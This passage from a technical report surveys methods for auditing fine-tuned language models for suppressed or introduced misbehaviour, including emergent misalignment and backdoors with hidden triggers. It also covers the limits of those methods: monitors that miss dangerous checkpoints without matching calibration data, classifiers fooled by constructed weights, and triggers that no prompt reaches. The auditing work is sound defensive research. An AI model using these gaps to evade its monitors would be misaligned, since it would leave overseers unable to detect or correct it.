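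1. For each possible next token, the auditor subtracts the fine-tuned model's log-probability from the baseline model's. Adding α times this difference to the baseline's log-probabilities and normalising gives a new distribution to sample from. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the baseline model at α = 0. Larger values of α exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning suppressed.
2. The auditor uses unlabelled samples to choose a value of α at which failures should be common but not yet close to certain. In the example this was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.
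3. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. The auditor extends this slope in a straight line back to α = 0 and α = −1.

With a slope of 1.5, for instance, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.121 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct sampling can require hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs for rates that low.

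The method assumes that the slope stays roughly constant. It also needs a judge who can recognise the failure, so it can measure a known behaviour but not discover unknown ones. Reichherzer and colleagues studied behaviour that fine-tuning suppresses, so an auditor worried about behaviour it introduces would have to exaggerate the change in the opposite direction.

### Behaviour that the prompts never elicit

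More samples don't help if none of the auditor's prompts would lead the model to misbehave. Kempf and colleagues had this problem with a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected the assumption in answers to WildChat prompts. The methods did detect that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These differences were real but were by-products of the training.

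Kempf and colleagues then checked the answers for the assumption and found that the model had never expressed it. Few of the prompts were suitable to elicit it, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. They conclude that no method can find a behavioural difference in outputs that do not contain it. This applies to every distance in this report, however many directions the auditor searches.

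Hidden triggers, or backdoors, are the extreme case. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the two output distributions can be identical. The auditor can widen the range of prompts but cannot try every possible one. This is the main reason to look inside the model when the developer allows it.

### Internal directions with a known meaning

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor works much like a projection test, but it projects the model's own activations onto directions chosen for their meaning. For each of seven traits, such as harmlessness, they wrote five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, combined each prompt with 30 questions, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the trait's direction. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each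 direction. A statistical model trained on runs with known misalignment rates used these seven measurements to predict the checkpoint's misalignment rate, and flagged the checkpoint if the prediction exceeded 6%.

They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from unseen datasets. The table gives the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed with different choices of direction.

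| Directions or features | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Seven leading principal components | 18.0% |
| 256 features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% |
| Seven traits of style, such as humour and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

This comparison is probably the most relevant evidence for choosing between projections. Random directions did worst and directions of greatest variation did better, but directions chosen for their connection with safety missed far fewer checkpoints than either. The comparison does not include the max-sliced distance, and it uses average activations instead of whole distributions.

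The monitor depends heavily on its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld three datasets of harmful advice from an expanded calibration set, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they withheld the extreme sports data as well, it missed 68.0%. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It also failed when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning. It usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour appeared, so it is more useful for reducing evaluation costs than for early warning.

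### Sparse features and how they drift

Kassem and colleagues developed MNEME, a method that does not require the auditor to choose traits in advance. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that represents the activations of two models with one shared set of features. They trained the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, which gave roughly 100,000 features. They then measured how strongly each feature contributes to each model, had a language model describe the features, and grouped the descriptions by subject. They treated the features that differ most between the models as predictions of side effects.

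Kassem and colleagues summarise MNEME's accuracy as up to 95%, but it varied widely with the task. Training a model to forget hazardous knowledge can also damage its knowledge of related subjects such as chemistry. In three models trained this way, MNEME predicted which subjects would be damaged with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 68.2% for the harmful behaviour in emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, it was 92.9%, slightly below the 94.1% that GPT-4o achieved by guessing the likely side effects.

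We can also learn little about false alarms from the 68.2%. Precision was 100% and accuracy equalled recall (the share of harmful cases found). This is only possible if the test contained no harmless cases, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Each pair of models may not need its own set of features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model describes the fine-tuned chat model's activations about equally well. They argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. When they studied refusal, they identified features of the base model that became active on harmful instructions after chat training. Intervening on these features confirmed that they help cause refusals.

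*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the drift of a feature as its average activation after training minus its average before. Like any comparison of means, this can understate a large change that affects few texts. A feature that goes from never being active to an activation of 5 on 1% of texts drifts by only 0.05. The paper also tracks how often each feature is active, which would make such a change easier to see. An auditor could also compute the Wasserstein distance for each feature, since a feature's activation on a text is a single number.

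### Traces in activations and weights

Minder and colleagues show that activation differences can reveal the purpose of a narrow fine-tune. They took the average activation difference on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, translated it into related words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect on the answers. They then gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions.

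The traces mostly reveal the subject of the training data, so they are better for identifying the intended change than for finding side effects. The agent reliably recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour from the traces alone in three of the six models with emergent misalignment. The traces also weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. The agents no longer identified the purpose reliably when there was as much unrelated text as original training data. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

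The weights can be examined without choosing any prompts. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the baseline model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and break each difference down by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vectors uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the directions in which the layer's output can change most. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. For each direction, they record the range of its cosine similarities with the model's activations on ordinary conversations, and flag any new text whose similarity falls outside that range. The n-th text sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction with probability at most about 2/n, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit is about 0.26% after a million texts.

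In eight of nine set-ups with hidden triggers, the method flagged at least 93% of the completions in which the trigger was present, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. For models trained to forget a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of completions on that subject. Zhong and Raghunathan also used it for open-ended audits, by reading the conversations at the extremes of each direction. They found that Qwen 2.5 7B used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a tendency that had not been documented. Such an audit only finds behaviour that some conversation in the collection brings out, so the auditor needs a text that activates a hidden trigger to learn what it does, even though the weights contain its effect.

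Weight differences can also mislead when the training method changes. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained a classifier on 38 sets of LoRA weights for a small Llama model. It perfectly separated harmful from harmless training when the harmful versions came from preference training, although the test set had only 11 examples. When Paul built altered weights directly from activation differences, the classifier rated all of them as healthier than every preference-trained version. The models with these built weights could no longer write coherent text, so this was an extreme test. Among 24 of the other models, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

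These methods require much more access than comparing outputs does, and an auditor with only API access cannot use any of them.

| Method | Access and data needed |
|---|---|
| Trait directions (Nghiem and colleagues) | Activations at each checkpoint, and earlier fine-tuning runs with measured misalignment |
| MNEME (Kassem and colleagues) | Activations of both models on about 200 million tokens |
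| Feature drift (Galichin and colleagues) | Activations of both models, and a sparse autoencoder for the baseline model |
| Activation traces (Minder and colleagues) | Activations of both models, and the ability to alter them while the model writes |
| Weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Weights of both models, and a large collection of ordinary conversations |
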